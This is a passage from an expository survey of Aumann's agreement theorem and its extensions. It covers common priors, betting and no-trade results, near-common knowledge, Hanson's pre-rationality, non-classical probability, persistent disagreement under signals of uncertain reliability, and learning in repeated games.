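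A slight bias in the coins is enough to prevent this kind of agreement, though. If both coins land heads 51 percent of the time, Alice's posterior for a match is 0.51 after heads and 0.49 after tails. Bob can therefore infer what she saw from her first statement, and he then knows whether the coins match.

Lehrer and Samet also determined for which events it can be common knowledge that both agents have the same posterior, strictly between 0 and 1. When the partitions are finite, some common prior makes this possible exactly if there is a world in which it is common knowledge that neither agent can tell whether the event happened. "The firms had the same result" meets this condition. "The first firm made a loss and the second a profit" does not, because the first firm knows this is false whenever it has made a profit. If the first firm states its probability for that event, it reveals its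 own result.

### Verdicts other than probabilities

Aumann's proof uses very little about probability. In the 1980s, Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach each extended it to any rule that assigns a verdict to a body of evidence. The verdict might be a probability, a diagnosis or a decision to buy. Harvey Lederman, the philosopher who wrote *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, states the condition that the rule d must satisfy for two bodies of evidence E and F:

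if E and F do not overlap, and d(E) = d(F) = a, then d(E ∪ F) = a

In words, suppose a doctor would operate if she learned E and would also operate if she learned F, where E and F cannot both be true. Then she should operate if she learns only that one of them is true. Given this *union condition*, the proof is nearly the same as before. If Alice's verdict is commonly known to be a, it is a in each of her cells in M. Merging those cells one at a time shows that d(M) = a. If Bob's verdict is commonly known to be b, the same argument shows that d(M) = b, so the verdicts are equal.

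Conditional probability satisfies the condition because the probability of A given E ∪ F is a weighted average of its probabilities given E and given F. A rule to convict whenever the probability of guilt is above 0.95 also satisfies it. Two jurors who have a common prior and use this rule therefore cannot have common knowledge that one would convict and the other would acquit.

Some sensible rules appear to violate this condition. Savage argued for the principle behind it with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win an election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would. Savage concluded that he should buy it without knowing who will win. Lederman changes the example to a bet with a bookmaker who charges a small fee and whose odds match the businessman's own probabilities. If the businessman knew which candidate would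 win, he would bet on that candidate. Since he doesn't know, he expects to lose the fee and should not bet.

Now suppose that Alice learns the winner early, Bob doesn't, and both facts are common knowledge. Then it is common knowledge that Alice should bet and Bob should not, although they follow the same rule. One could reply that betting on the Republican and betting on the Democrat are different verdicts, and Lederman leaves open whether the example refutes the formal condition. Agents who hold sets of probabilities can also violate the condition.

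Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum raised another problem in 1990. If E and F are two of Alice's cells, her total evidence can never be E ∪ F, because she always knows which cell she is in. It is therefore unclear why the rule's prescription for that evidence should matter. Lederman answers that the rule is about what anyone with that evidence should conclude, whether or not Alice could have it.

Dov Samet avoids the problem with a different principle, which Pacuit illustrates with two detectives trained at the same academy. If Bob knows that Alice has all his evidence and perhaps more, and he knows her conclusion, he should conclude the same. Samet then adds a third detective who gets all his information from television, so the other two know at least as much as he does. Samet requires that the principle can hold for all three. Suppose the third detective knows only what is common knowledge between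 Alice and Bob. If their conclusions are common knowledge, he knows both and must adopt both, so the conclusions must be the same.

### What the agents must know about each other

The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann wondered whether his theorem was evidence against such common priors, since people who respect one another's opinions often disagree openly. He did not consider such disagreement conclusive, because even these people may suspect each other of systematic bias in handling evidence.

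Lederman examines suspicions of this kind in general. He distinguishes what is true of the agents from what they commonly know about themselves. Aumann's model gives the agents the same prior in every world, so they commonly know which prior they share. Lederman finds four such assumptions of common knowledge that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. The agents must commonly know which prior they share, that they all update by conditioning on their evidence, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that all their evidence is true. He gives examples in which just one of these assumptions fails and the agents agree to disagree, even though they have a common prior and update it correctly.

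In the first example, there are six worlds, numbered 1 to 6, and two agents called Evens and Odds. Evens has a uniform prior and learns whether the world is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}. Her posterior probability that the number is even is always 1/2. Odds learns only whether the number is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). In the low worlds his prior is uniform, so his posterior for an even number is 1/3. In the high worlds his prior gives 4/9 to world 5 and 1/9 to each of the other five worlds, so his posterior is (1/9 + 1/9)/(6/9), which is also 1/3.

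Odds's posterior is therefore 1/3 in every world and Evens's is 1/2 in every world, so both are common knowledge. In world 1, Evens and Odds have the same prior, each knows this, and both update correctly. But Odds cannot rule out world 3, and in world 3 Evens could not rule out world 4, where Odds would have a different prior. Aumann's proof fails because it adds up Odds's cells under a single prior. Under the uniform prior, his posterior would be 1/3 in the low worlds and 2/3 in the high ones, so it would not be common knowledge.

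A defender of the theorem can reply that if rationality requires a particular prior, Evens and Odds don't commonly know that they are rational. In Lederman's second example, the agents commonly know that they share a prior, but not which prior it is, and they still disagree. The defender could answer that one can work out the rational prior by pure thought, so fully rational agents would be certain of it. Lederman finds this hard to accept, because the right prior may depend on physical facts that the agents don't know, and even if it doesn't, a rational person may be unsure of some truths that one could in principle prove. The defender's position seems strongest when the agents have a public source for their prior, such as the rules of a card game, and it is much weaker for scientists who have never written their priors down.

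The defence works better for conditioning. In Lederman's example, Diotima updates correctly in the actual world but would have weighed her evidence wrongly in others, so her posterior is the same in every world. He grants that this could not happen if the agents had common knowledge of each other's rationality, in a sense that includes conditioning. The example therefore does not undermine the theorem for such agents, but it matters for people who suspect each other of bias.

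The third assumption can fail because of imperfect eyesight. Clarisse looks from a distance at one of six equally likely rectangles, two of medium shape and four of extreme shape. If it is extreme, she cannot tell it from one of the medium ones. If it is medium, she cannot tell it from the other medium one or from two of the extreme ones. Either way, half of the rectangles she considers possible are extreme, so her posterior for "extreme" is always 1/2. Walter, who sees nothing, gives it 2/3. Both numbers are common knowledge. The sets of worlds that Clarisse considers possible overlap, so adding them up would count some worlds more than once. She doesn't know exactly what she can and cannot rule out; if she did, she could work out which rectangle it was. In a version with two more outcomes, they disagree even when Clarisse does know what she knows, as long as Walter can't be sure that she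 does.

Partitions assume more self-knowledge than the theorem needs. Lederman proves a version for agents who may fail to know what they do not know, provided that they always know what they know and their evidence is always true. Relaxing the assumptions further is delicate. Lederman's *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives a counterexample to a 1989 theorem of Geanakoplos that assumed less, and proposes a different condition.

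The fourth assumption is probably the hardest to defend when the agents are ordinary people. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, α and β. An agent called Yes becomes certain of β in either world, and an agent called Maybe learns nothing. If the actual world is β, neither agent believes anything false. They have a common prior, and each knows what the other believes. But Yes gives α probability 0 and Maybe gives it 1/2. Maybe has no reason to move toward Yes's view, because Yes would be just as certain of β if the actual world were α. A defender can insist that only truths count as evidence, so an agent who is wrongly certain is not fully rational. Lederman replies that such an agent may still be reasonable, and that such failures of full rationality may be common.

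These examples weaken a popular argument that rational people must have different priors. Some economists have inferred from Aumann's theorem that scientists who know each other's views well and still disagree after decades of discussion did not start from the same prior. But the scientists may instead be unsure which prior they share, or whether each other's evidence is sound. They may also lack common knowledge of each other's opinions. Lederman thinks such common knowledge is rarer than people often claim, though he doesn't rely on this.

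The dialogue theorem depends on the same assumptions. In the nine-world example, Bob rules out world 4 only because he is sure Alice would have said 1 there. If he thought she might have a different prior or might have misread her gauge, he could not rule it out from her second "1/3". Knowing the shared prior up to some finite level of "she knows that he knows" is not enough either, because for any such level Lederman can construct agents who have that knowledge and still agree to disagree.

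## How nearly equal the priors must be, from 1989

Aumann's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have exactly the same prior and that their posteriors are exactly common knowledge. Real agents probably never meet either condition. It therefore matters how fast agreement breaks down as these conditions weaken, and whether rational agents can have different priors at all.

### Whether rational people must share a prior

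Harsanyi held that only a difference in information can justify a difference in probabilities. Aumann noticed that much of the work on reconciling expert opinions assumes this. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. This makes sense if the estimates convey evidence, but it is hard to see why experts should revise them if they differ only because the experts have different innate priors.

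Most economists have adopted Harsanyi's view in practice. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, found this odd, because Savage's theory derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each person, yet economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their priors. One practical reason to assume a common prior is that a model with arbitrary priors can produce almost any outcome, and so explains very little. Morris thought perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption was that people with a common prior could never disagree publicly, whereas apparently rational people do so all the time.

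The merging theorem gives no reason to expect that experience will bring people's different priors together if they have seen different data.

The economist Faruk Gul raised a more basic problem with the common prior. Aumann had claimed in 1987 that equilibrium in games follows unavoidably from the Bayesian view of the world. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023, first appeared 1998), Gul distinguishes two readings of Aumann's model. In the first, the model only records what Alice and Bob now believe about the facts and about each other. The earlier stage at which they held a prior is then meaningless, and so is the assumption that they shared it. In the second, the earlier stage is real, but Gul considers this reading distinctively non-Bayesian and still finds the common prior problematic.

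Aumann replied in the same year. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, cites the reply for the argument that common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior, because rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. This argument relies on Harsanyi's premise, and someone who agrees with Savage that rationality requires only coherent probabilities has no reason to accept that premise.

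### Bets that both sides expect to win

Part of Gul's objection disappears if we can state what a common prior implies about the agents' present beliefs, and we can state this in terms of bets.

Take the two firms from Lehrer and Samet's example, each of which knows only its own result, but give them different priors.

| | Both profit | Only the first profits | Only the second profits | Both lose |
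|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm's prior | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Second firm's prior | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Whatever its own result, the first firm gives probability 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 to the results being the same, and the second gives it 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Both numbers are common knowledge. Suppose the first firm pays the second 0.55 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the results are the same and nothing otherwise. The first firm expects to gain 0.7 − 0.55 = 0.15, and the second expects to gain 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15. It is therefore common knowledge that both firms expect to gain from the bet, even though one firm's gain is the other's loss.

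This could not happen with a common prior. If each firm expected to gain in every one of its cells, each firm's average gain under the common prior would be positive. But the two averages must add up to zero, because the payoffs do.

Conversely, if the agents have no common prior, there is a bet that they all expect to win, and this is common knowledge among them. According to Hellman's *Almost common priors* (2013), Morris proved this for finite models, and Yossi Feinberg independently proved it for a class of models that includes infinite ones. Hellman describes Dov Samet's proof as the most accessible.

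Samet notes in *Common Priors and Markov Chains* (1996) that his proof follows directly from a simple observation about which priors fit an agent's posteriors. The posteriors fix the relative probabilities of the worlds within each of her cells but not the probabilities of the cells, so the priors that fit are exactly the weighted averages of her posteriors in the different cells. These priors form a convex set. If Alice's set and Bob's set overlap, any prior in the overlap is a common prior. If they do not, a flat surface separates them. The equation of that surface has one coefficient for each world, and these coefficients, shifted by a constant, are the payoffs of the bet. Alice's posteriors all lie on one side of the surface and Bob's on the other, so in every cell Alice expects to gain from these payoffs and Bob from the opposite ones.

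Bets can show that priors differ even when Aumann's theorem does not apply. Suppose the first firm gives equal results a probability of 0.7 after a profit and 0.6 after a loss, while the second still gives 0.4. The first firm's posterior is no longer common knowledge, so the theorem does not apply. But if the second firm sells the ticket to the first for 0.5, the first expects to gain at least 0.1 in either case and the second expects to gain 0.1, so they have no common prior.

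Samet offers a different test for a common prior, using repeated expectations. In the nine-world example, we take Alice's probability for "3 or 4", then Bob's expectation of her probability, then her expectation of his expectation, and so on. These values converge to a single number, the same in every world. When the meet has one cell, a common prior exists if and only if, for every quantity the agents might estimate, the limit is the same whichever agent starts. In the nine-world example, the limit is 2/9, the prior probability of the event, whichever agent starts. In the table above, it is 0.7 if the first firm starts and 0.4 if the second does.

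Neither test mentions an earlier time. Bonanno and Nehring's *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (1996) likewise restates the assumption without an earlier stage, to answer objections like Gul's. These restatements make the assumption meaningful, but they don't show that rational agents must satisfy it. An outsider could buy the ticket from the second firm for 0.45 and sell it to the first for 0.65, making 0.20 without risk. A single person who accepted both trades would be irrational, but it is much less clear that the two firms are, because each is content with its own trade.

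In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a related result about markets, the *no-trade theorem*, which says that if traders have a common prior and have already made every trade that benefits them all, new private information alone will not lead them to trade again. This is because an offer to trade is itself evidence. In world 1 of the nine-world example, Bob at first wants to buy a ticket on "3 or 4" at a price of 0.40, and Alice wants to sell it. But their offers reveal as much as their stated posteriors did. If Alice is still willing to sell after Bob has offered to buy, he can rule out 4. The ticket is then worth only 1/3 to him, so he withdraws.

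People do speculate, perhaps because they have different priors or misjudge what other people's offers reveal. They may also trade for reasons the theorem allows, such as to insure against a new risk.

### Priors that are nearly equal

Hellman measures how far agents are from having a common prior. For two agents whose meet is a single cell, the *prior distance* δ is the smallest total variation distance between any prior that could have produced Alice's posteriors and any that could have produced Bob's. If δ is zero, the same prior could have produced both agents' posteriors. Hellman proves that if the agents' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most δ.

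If Alice's posterior for an event is q in every cell, any prior that could have produced her posteriors also gives the event probability q. The same holds for Bob, with r in place of q. The total variation distance between two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so the distance between Alice's and Bob's priors is at least the difference between q and r. In the table above, the firms' posteriors for equal results are 0.7 and 0.4, so any priors that fit them must be at least 0.3 apart. The firms' priors are 0.3 apart, so δ is 0.3.

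Prior distance also limits bets. The two sides cannot both expect to gain more than δ/2 times the difference between the bet's best and worst payoffs. The firms' ticket has a difference of 1, so the limit is 0.15 each, which is what they expect at a price of 0.55. If δ were one billionth, both sides could expect to gain a dollar only if the bet's best and worst payoffs were at least two billion dollars apart. Such a small difference in priors would hardly matter for agents with ordinary budgets.

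The priors the agents actually started from may matter less than one would think. One of Hellman's examples has eight worlds. Alice's prior gives 1/9 to each of the first six and 1/6 to each of the last two. Bob's gives 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. Alice learns whether the world is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8}, and Bob learns whether it is in the first four or the last four. Their priors are about 0.19 apart, but each prior is uniform within each of its owner's cells. Alice and Bob therefore have the posteriors they would have had if both had started with 1/8 on every world, so δ is zero and they cannot have common knowledge of a disagreement.

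More information can only reduce δ, and Hellman shows that if the agents never rule out a world within their own cells, δ reaches zero after a limited number of refinements of their partitions. For two agents, the limit is the number of worlds minus the total number of cells, plus one. The firms have four worlds and four cells, so one refinement is enough. If the first firm, whenever it makes a profit, also learns the second's result, all the posteriors fit a common prior with weights of 4, 21, 6 and 14 out of 45, in the order of the table.

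Hellman suggests that this might justify assuming a common prior for agents who have already learned a good deal. But the justification is limited, because the agents may still disagree. If both firms make a loss, the first still gives 0.7 to equal results and the second still gives 0.4. Their disagreement is no longer common knowledge, though, because the second firm can't rule out that the first made a profit and knows whether the results are equal.

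Small differences in priors can also have large effects. Bach and Perea, in *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, give an example with three worlds. Alice's prior assigns them probabilities ε, 0 and 1 − ε, and Bob's assigns them 0, ε and 1 − ε, where ε > 0 can be as small as we like. Both then learn that the third world is not the actual one. Alice is now certain of the first world and Bob of the second, and this is common knowledge.

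The example does not contradict Hellman's theorem, because the relevant distance between the priors is the one within the commonly known cell. Here that cell contains only the first two worlds, and the distance is 1. In general, if the priors are ε apart and one of them gives the cell probability m, they can be at most ε/m apart after both agents learn that the world is in the cell. Close priors therefore guarantee close posteriors only if the commonly known cell is not very improbable. A difference of 0.001 can grow to at most 0.01 in a cell with probability 0.1, but to 1 in a cell with probability 0.001.

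Bach and Perea warn against dismissing such surprises as irrelevant, because an event that players initially believed would not happen can strongly affect what they do later in a game. They also study agents with a ranked list of priors, who use a later prior only when the evidence was impossible under all the earlier ones. Such agents agree if their lists are identical, but an arbitrarily small difference anywhere in the lists can leave one agent certain of an event and the other certain it is false, with both certainties common knowledge.

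### Posteriors that are nearly common knowledge

In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet kept the common prior and weakened common knowledge instead. An agent *p-believes* an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. The event is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. They proved that if two agents have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). As p approaches 1, this bound approaches zero, which gives the equal posteriors of Aumann's theorem.

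Suppose a machine draws a whole number from 1 to 11, each equally likely. Alice has a light that comes on only for 11, and Bob has one that comes on only for 10. The event is that the number is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. If both lights are off, Alice considers 1 to 10 possible, so her posterior is 5/10. Bob considers 1 to 9 and 11 possible, so his is 4/10. Each gives probability 0.9 to both lights being off, so whenever both are off, that fact and the two posteriors are common 0.9-belief. The posteriors are not common knowledge, because Alice can't rule out 10, and if the number were 10, Bob would be certain of the event. The posteriors differ by 0.1, and the theorem allows a gap of up to 0.2.

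The proof adapts Aumann's. Let F be the event that both lights are off, and let x be the probability of the event in question given F. In the example, x is 4/9. At least a share p of the weight of Alice's cell lies inside F, so her posterior is an average in which x has a weight of at least p. The rest can contribute anything from 0 to 1 − p, so her posterior lies between px and px + (1 − p). Bob's posterior lies in the same interval, by the same reasoning, so the two differ by at most 1 − p, which is half the original bound. In the example, the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.5, and the two posteriors are its endpoints.

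Aumann's theorem is therefore robust if the agents are almost sure of one another's posteriors at every level, but not if they are completely sure only up to some finite level. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) starts with any finite model in which the agents' priors rule out the same worlds. It shows that, for any number N, some other finite model with a common prior gives the agents the same knowledge and beliefs about one another up to level N. Two people could therefore have posteriors of 0.7 and 0.4, and know this to a million levels, without showing that their priors differ. This weakens the argument from public disagreement that Morris found compelling, since observers can't easily tell common knowledge from many levels of knowledge.

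### Where the priors came from

These results leave open whether a rational agent may keep a prior that she knows others do not share. Hanson approaches this question by considering her beliefs about the origin of her prior. If she learned that an experiment on her brain had caused her firm belief that fleas sing, it would seem irrational to keep that belief. It might be just as irrational for her to be more optimistic than her sister only because she inherited a different gene.

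The usual models cannot express such thoughts, because every agent in them is always certain of everyone's prior. Hanson adds a *pre-prior*, which gives probabilities to the ordinary facts and to the priors that the agents might have received. He then imposes a condition that he calls *pre-rationality*. If q is Alice's pre-prior, it says that for every event E

q(E | Alice received prior p and Bob received prior r) = p(E)

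Alice's prior must equal her pre-prior updated on which priors she and Bob received. Bob's prior must meet the same condition with his own pre-prior, which can differ from Alice's.

In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Suppose Alice's prior gives an open universe a probability of 0.8 and Bob's gives it 0.3, and that they were equally likely to have received each other's priors. If the assignment of priors had nothing to do with the universe, an open universe would be equally probable under both assignments. But Alice's condition requires that probability to be 0.8 if she received the first prior and 0.3 if she received the second, so she can't believe that the assignment was unrelated to the universe.

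To keep her prior, she has to believe that the assignment depended on whether the universe is open or closed. Her pre-prior for an open universe is the average of 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.55. By Bayes' rule, her probability of receiving the 0.8 prior was (0.5 × 0.8)/0.55, or about 73 percent, if the universe is open, but only about 22 percent if it is closed. Bob has to believe the same about himself, so the two must also disagree about how their priors were assigned. He thinks that in an open universe Alice had only about a 27 percent chance of receiving the 0.8 prior.

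It is hard to find a scientific theory that would support either of them. Under Mendel's rules, siblings have the same chance of inheriting a gene for optimism, regardless of which has more reason to be optimistic. Hanson similarly argues that standard theories of culture give little reason to think some children are better than others at picking up the more accurate beliefs around them. Under the condition, two agents who agree closely enough about such origins must have the same prior.

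The argument depends on whether pre-rationality is a reasonable demand. One worry is that nobody ever held a pre-prior, and that we learned what we know about genes long after we began to have beliefs. Hanson accepts that pre-priors are counterfactual, and he shows that the results still hold if both sides of the pre-rationality condition take this background knowledge into account.

A more serious worry is that the condition covers every prior Alice might have received, including absurd ones. She must believe that if she had received a prior on which fleas almost certainly sing, fleas would almost certainly have sung. Most of us would say that with such a prior we would have been wrong. *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* discusses a person who thinks her beliefs would have been mistaken if she had been born in the Dark Ages, and quotes a reply from Hanson. He grants that somebody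 who reasonably believes "if a crazy person had programmed me, I would have crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational by his definition. He says his main purpose was to support the claim that people who aren't crazy, and who commonly believe this of one another, do not agree to disagree. That claim is narrower than one about all rational agents, and it seems easier to defend.

The condition also doesn't determine what to change when it fails. Alice could move her prior toward Bob's, or she could adopt a pre-prior under which the process that produced their priors favoured her. For genes, the second option conflicts with good evidence. For less well understood influences, such as a scientific education, she may have more room to think her own was better.

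Someone else may choose an agent's prior. Suppose an engineer sets an instrument's prior for rain from local weather records. She would have chosen a lower prior in a drier place, so the prior depends on the facts in the way Hanson requires, and the instrument can reasonably keep it. Suppose instead that she gives an agent a universal prior and picks the machine that defines it for convenience. Her choice then has nothing to do with the agent's environment, so the agent should hold the same probabilities whichever machine she picked. But its probabilities depend on the machine. The agent could average over the machines she might have picked, but it would need weights for the average, and those would also come from her.

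Such an agent can therefore use pre-rationality to check whether its prior fits its beliefs about its designer, but not whether either is sensible. An agent with a bizarre prior and an equally bizarre account of why its designer chose it would still be pre-rational. But if the agent and the designer have the same pre-prior, pre-rationality requires both their priors to equal the same conditional probability, and therefore each other. If their priors differ, each must regard the other's prior as uninformative once it knows its own, though they could still learn from each other's evidence.

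### Agreement without classical probability

*Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Leifer and Duarte, 2026) extends the theorem to agents who describe a system by a quantum state instead of a probability distribution, while still modelling what they know by partitions. If the agents start from the same assignment of states and their updated states are common knowledge, those states are equal. As in Aumann's proof, the argument adds up an agent's cells, which works because the state given a union of cells is a weighted average of the states given each cell. The same reasoning covers a broad class of generalised probability theories. The theorem failed in some earlier attempts to extend it to quantum theory, and Leifer and Duarte stress that their result depends on how they model knowledge and updating.

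In *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues allow individual worlds to have negative probabilities, as some descriptions of quantum systems do, as long as every observable event has a probability between 0 and 1. The agreement theorem still holds for common knowledge. It can fail for *common certainty*, which requires only that the agents give probability 1 to each other's posteriors, to each other's certainty of them, and so on. In a simpler example, four worlds have probabilities 1/4, 1/2, −1/4 and 1/2, and the event is {1,3,4}. Alice learns that the world is 1, so she is certain of the event. Bob learns that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his posterior is (1/4 − 1/4)/(1/2) = 0. Alice is also certain that Bob gives the event probability zero, which could not happen with ordinary probabilities. Even with negative probabilities, agents cannot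 have common certainty of a disagreement if they are able to communicate that certainty, whether or not they do.

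## When shared observations fail to bring agreement, from 1993

Two people who watch the same informative data can keep disagreeing even when neither rules out the truth, although Savage expected such people to end up agreeing, whatever their priors. The data may fit more than one hidden fact, so the observers keep interpreting them differently. Or the observers may be part of each other's environment, so each has to predict someone who is trying to predict her.

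### A signal of unknown reliability

Suppose a light on a control panel flashes green or red once a minute, and a hidden valve is either open or closed. If the wiring is correct, green is more common when the valve is open and red is more common when it is closed; crossed wires reverse this. Alice and Bob each assign probability 1/2 to the valve being open, but Alice assigns probability 0.8 to correct wiring and Bob assigns 0.2. Neither knows how noisy the light is, so both spread their probability evenly over the possible long-run shares of green, from 1/2 to 1 where green is more common and from 0 to 1/2 where red is.

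This is a case of a model that Acemoglu and colleagues set out in 2006. The state is A or B, and in each state the signals a and b come up independently, with fixed but unknown probabilities. An agent has a prior π for A, and for each state she has a probability density over the long-run share of a-signals, g_A or g_B. If r of the first n signals are a, the probability she gave to the data in state A is

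P(data | A) = ∫ p^r (1 − p)^(n−r) g_A(p) dp

where p runs from 0 to 1. For state B, g_B takes the place of g_A. The factor p^r (1 − p)^(n−r) is the same in both integrals. It peaks at p = r/n, and the peak becomes narrower as n grows. In the limit, each integral is therefore the area under the peak times the density at the long-run share ρ. The area cancels when we divide one integral by the other:

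P(data | B) / P(data | A) → R(ρ) = g_B(ρ) / g_A(ρ)

By Bayes' rule, the agent's posterior for A then approaches

1 / (1 + R(ρ) · (1 − π)/π)

If both densities are positive at ρ, this limit lies strictly between 0 and 1 and still depends on the prior. More signals only help the agent measure ρ, so once she knows ρ exactly, she learns nothing more about the state from them.

Suppose the light turns out to be green 60 percent of the time. Alice assigned probability 0.8 to the green share being above one half if the valve is open. Spreading that 0.8 evenly over an interval of length 1/2 gives a density of 1.6. The other densities are calculated the same way.

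| | Density at 60% green, valve open | Density at 60% green, valve closed | R | Limiting posterior for "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.8 |
| Bob | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.2 |

Both started at 1/2, and the same endless data have taken Alice to 0.8 and Bob to 0.2. (The derivation assumes continuous densities. These ones jump at one half, but smoothing the jump would not change their values at 0.6.)

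The result is compatible with the merging theorem of 1962, which is about forecasts of the data. Averaged over the two positions of the valve, Alice's density for the share of green is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1 at every value, and so is Bob's. They therefore have the same prior over streams of flashes and always make the same forecasts, even though they disagree about the valve. After 60 green flashes in 100, for example, both assign a probability of 61/102 to the next flash being green. In less symmetrical cases, the agents' forecasts may differ at first, but they still merge as long as all the densities are positive everywhere.

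A hidden fact is *identified* if each long-run pattern in the data could occur under only one answer. The valve's position is not identified, because 60 percent of the flashes could be green whether the valve is open or closed. Observing more flashes will not reveal the position, but someone could determine it by inspecting the wires.

Talking will not help Alice and Bob either, because they have no private information to share. If they know each other's priors, their posteriors are common knowledge, but Aumann's theorem does not apply because they started with different priors, which agreed about the valve but not about the wiring.

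They can also foresee the disagreement. Before the first flash, both would pay 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the valve is open, so they have no reason to trade it. After a long run of mostly green flashes, the ticket is worth 0.80 to Alice and 0.20 to Bob. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that such people may trade only after they receive public information. They also prove that if two agents' ratios R differ by at least some fixed amount at every possible share, then for some priors the data are certain to increase the agents' disagreement.

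If Alice and Bob were both certain that the wiring was correct, they would eventually agree about the valve, even if they disagreed about how noisy the light was. But people may not know which way a signal points. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives the example of inspectors who look for nuclear residue. Residue at three sites would look like proof of a secret weapons programme. But if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, we would suspect that their instruments were reacting to something else.

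Certainty about the signals can also keep an agent's forecasts wrong, however much she observes. Suppose Alice is sure that the light is green exactly 70 percent of the time when the valve is open and 30 percent when it is closed. If the light is actually green 60 percent of the time, she becomes certain that the valve is open, attributes the difference to chance, and keeps forecasting green at 70 percent.

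### How a small doubt can prevent agreement

The 2016 paper's main theorem shows that even a small doubt about the signals can cause more than a small disagreement. For any model in which each agent is certain of the long-run share in each state, the economists construct a way of adding doubt, with densities that are positive everywhere. As this doubt shrinks to nothing, each agent becomes almost certain that she will learn the true state, but also almost certain that her limiting posterior and the other agent's will differ by more than some fixed amount. If the agents have different priors for the state, then once the doubt is small enough, they will disagree by more than a fixed amount whatever the long-run share turns out to be.

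Suppose Alice expects the light to be green 71 percent of the time if the valve is open and 29 percent if it is closed. Bob expects 69 and 31 percent. Each assigns probability 0.99 to being right to within half a percentage point and 0.01 to the light being useless, in which case every share of green is equally likely whether the valve is open or closed. Both assign probability 1/2 to the valve being open.

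If the share is 71 percent, Alice's ratio R is about 0.0001, so she becomes almost certain that the valve is open. But 71 percent is outside the ranges that Bob expected, so he concludes that the light is useless and returns to 1/2. Alice is almost certain in advance that the share will fall in one of her ranges, so she expects that she will learn the truth and Bob will not. Bob expects the reverse. The disagreement stays close to 1/2 even if we make the doubt smaller, the ranges narrower and the two expectations closer together, as long as the ranges do not overlap.

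The disagreement takes a long time to appear, though. If the share of green stays at 71 percent, Bob's probability that the valve is open is about 0.999 after 1,000 flashes, 0.86 after 10,000 and 0.50 after 20,000. At first he has enough data to distinguish 69 percent from 31 percent but not from 71 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove in general that if the agents would agree in the model with no doubt, then a small enough doubt keeps their beliefs close together for as long as we like before they separate. Disagreement in the limit may not matter to someone who will see only a few thousand signals.

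Whether agreement survives also depends on the kind of doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the case in which, as the doubt shrinks, the ratios R converge uniformly near the shares the agents expect. Agreement then survives exactly when each agent's ratio against the true state goes to zero at the share the *other* agent expects in that state.

This depends on how quickly an agent's density falls for shares far from the one she expects. Suppose Alice expects a share near 0.6 if the valve is open, Bob expects one near 0.9, and the share is 0.6. Bob's expectation is wrong by 0.3 if the valve is open and by 0.5 if it is closed, since he then expected 0.1. If his density falls as the inverse square of the error, his ratio is (0.3/0.5)² = 0.36 however concentrated his beliefs are, and his posterior for "open" stays at about 0.74. If he instead expects errors to follow a normal curve with a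 standard deviation of 0.1, his ratio is e^−8, or about 0.0003. The ratio falls to zero as the curve narrows, so he ends up agreeing with Alice.

The agents will therefore still agree if they consider large errors extremely unlikely. This condition is more restrictive than it looks, because someone who expects normally distributed errors but isn't sure of their typical size ends up with a density that falls more slowly, like Bob's first one.

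### Learning to predict another learner

Unlike the light, another person might react to what Alice thinks of them. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) restates their result. The players see one another's moves, and each knows her own payoffs. A *strategy* gives the probabilities of a player's next move after every possible history. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and chooses a strategy that maximises her expected payoff under that prior, with later rounds counting for less.

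The theorem also requires the actual course of play to be absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs. This holds if each player has a grain of truth about the others' strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Under the theorem's conditions, for any margin ε, with probability one there is a time after which play looks, to within ε, like an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only her own strategy.

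The merging theorem explains why. The players' forecasts of future play merge with its actual probabilities, so each player eventually chooses a best response to a nearly correct forecast. The players do not need to start with a common prior or know one another's payoffs.

The hard part is finding beliefs that satisfy the condition. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each in a round if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Consider all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", where t may be infinite. If Alice is sure that Bob will start defecting in round 10, her best response is to start in round 9, which is a strategy of the same form. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that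 a best response to any prior over these strategies is also one of them. Each player can therefore have a grain of truth about the other, and they end up cooperating forever or defecting forever.

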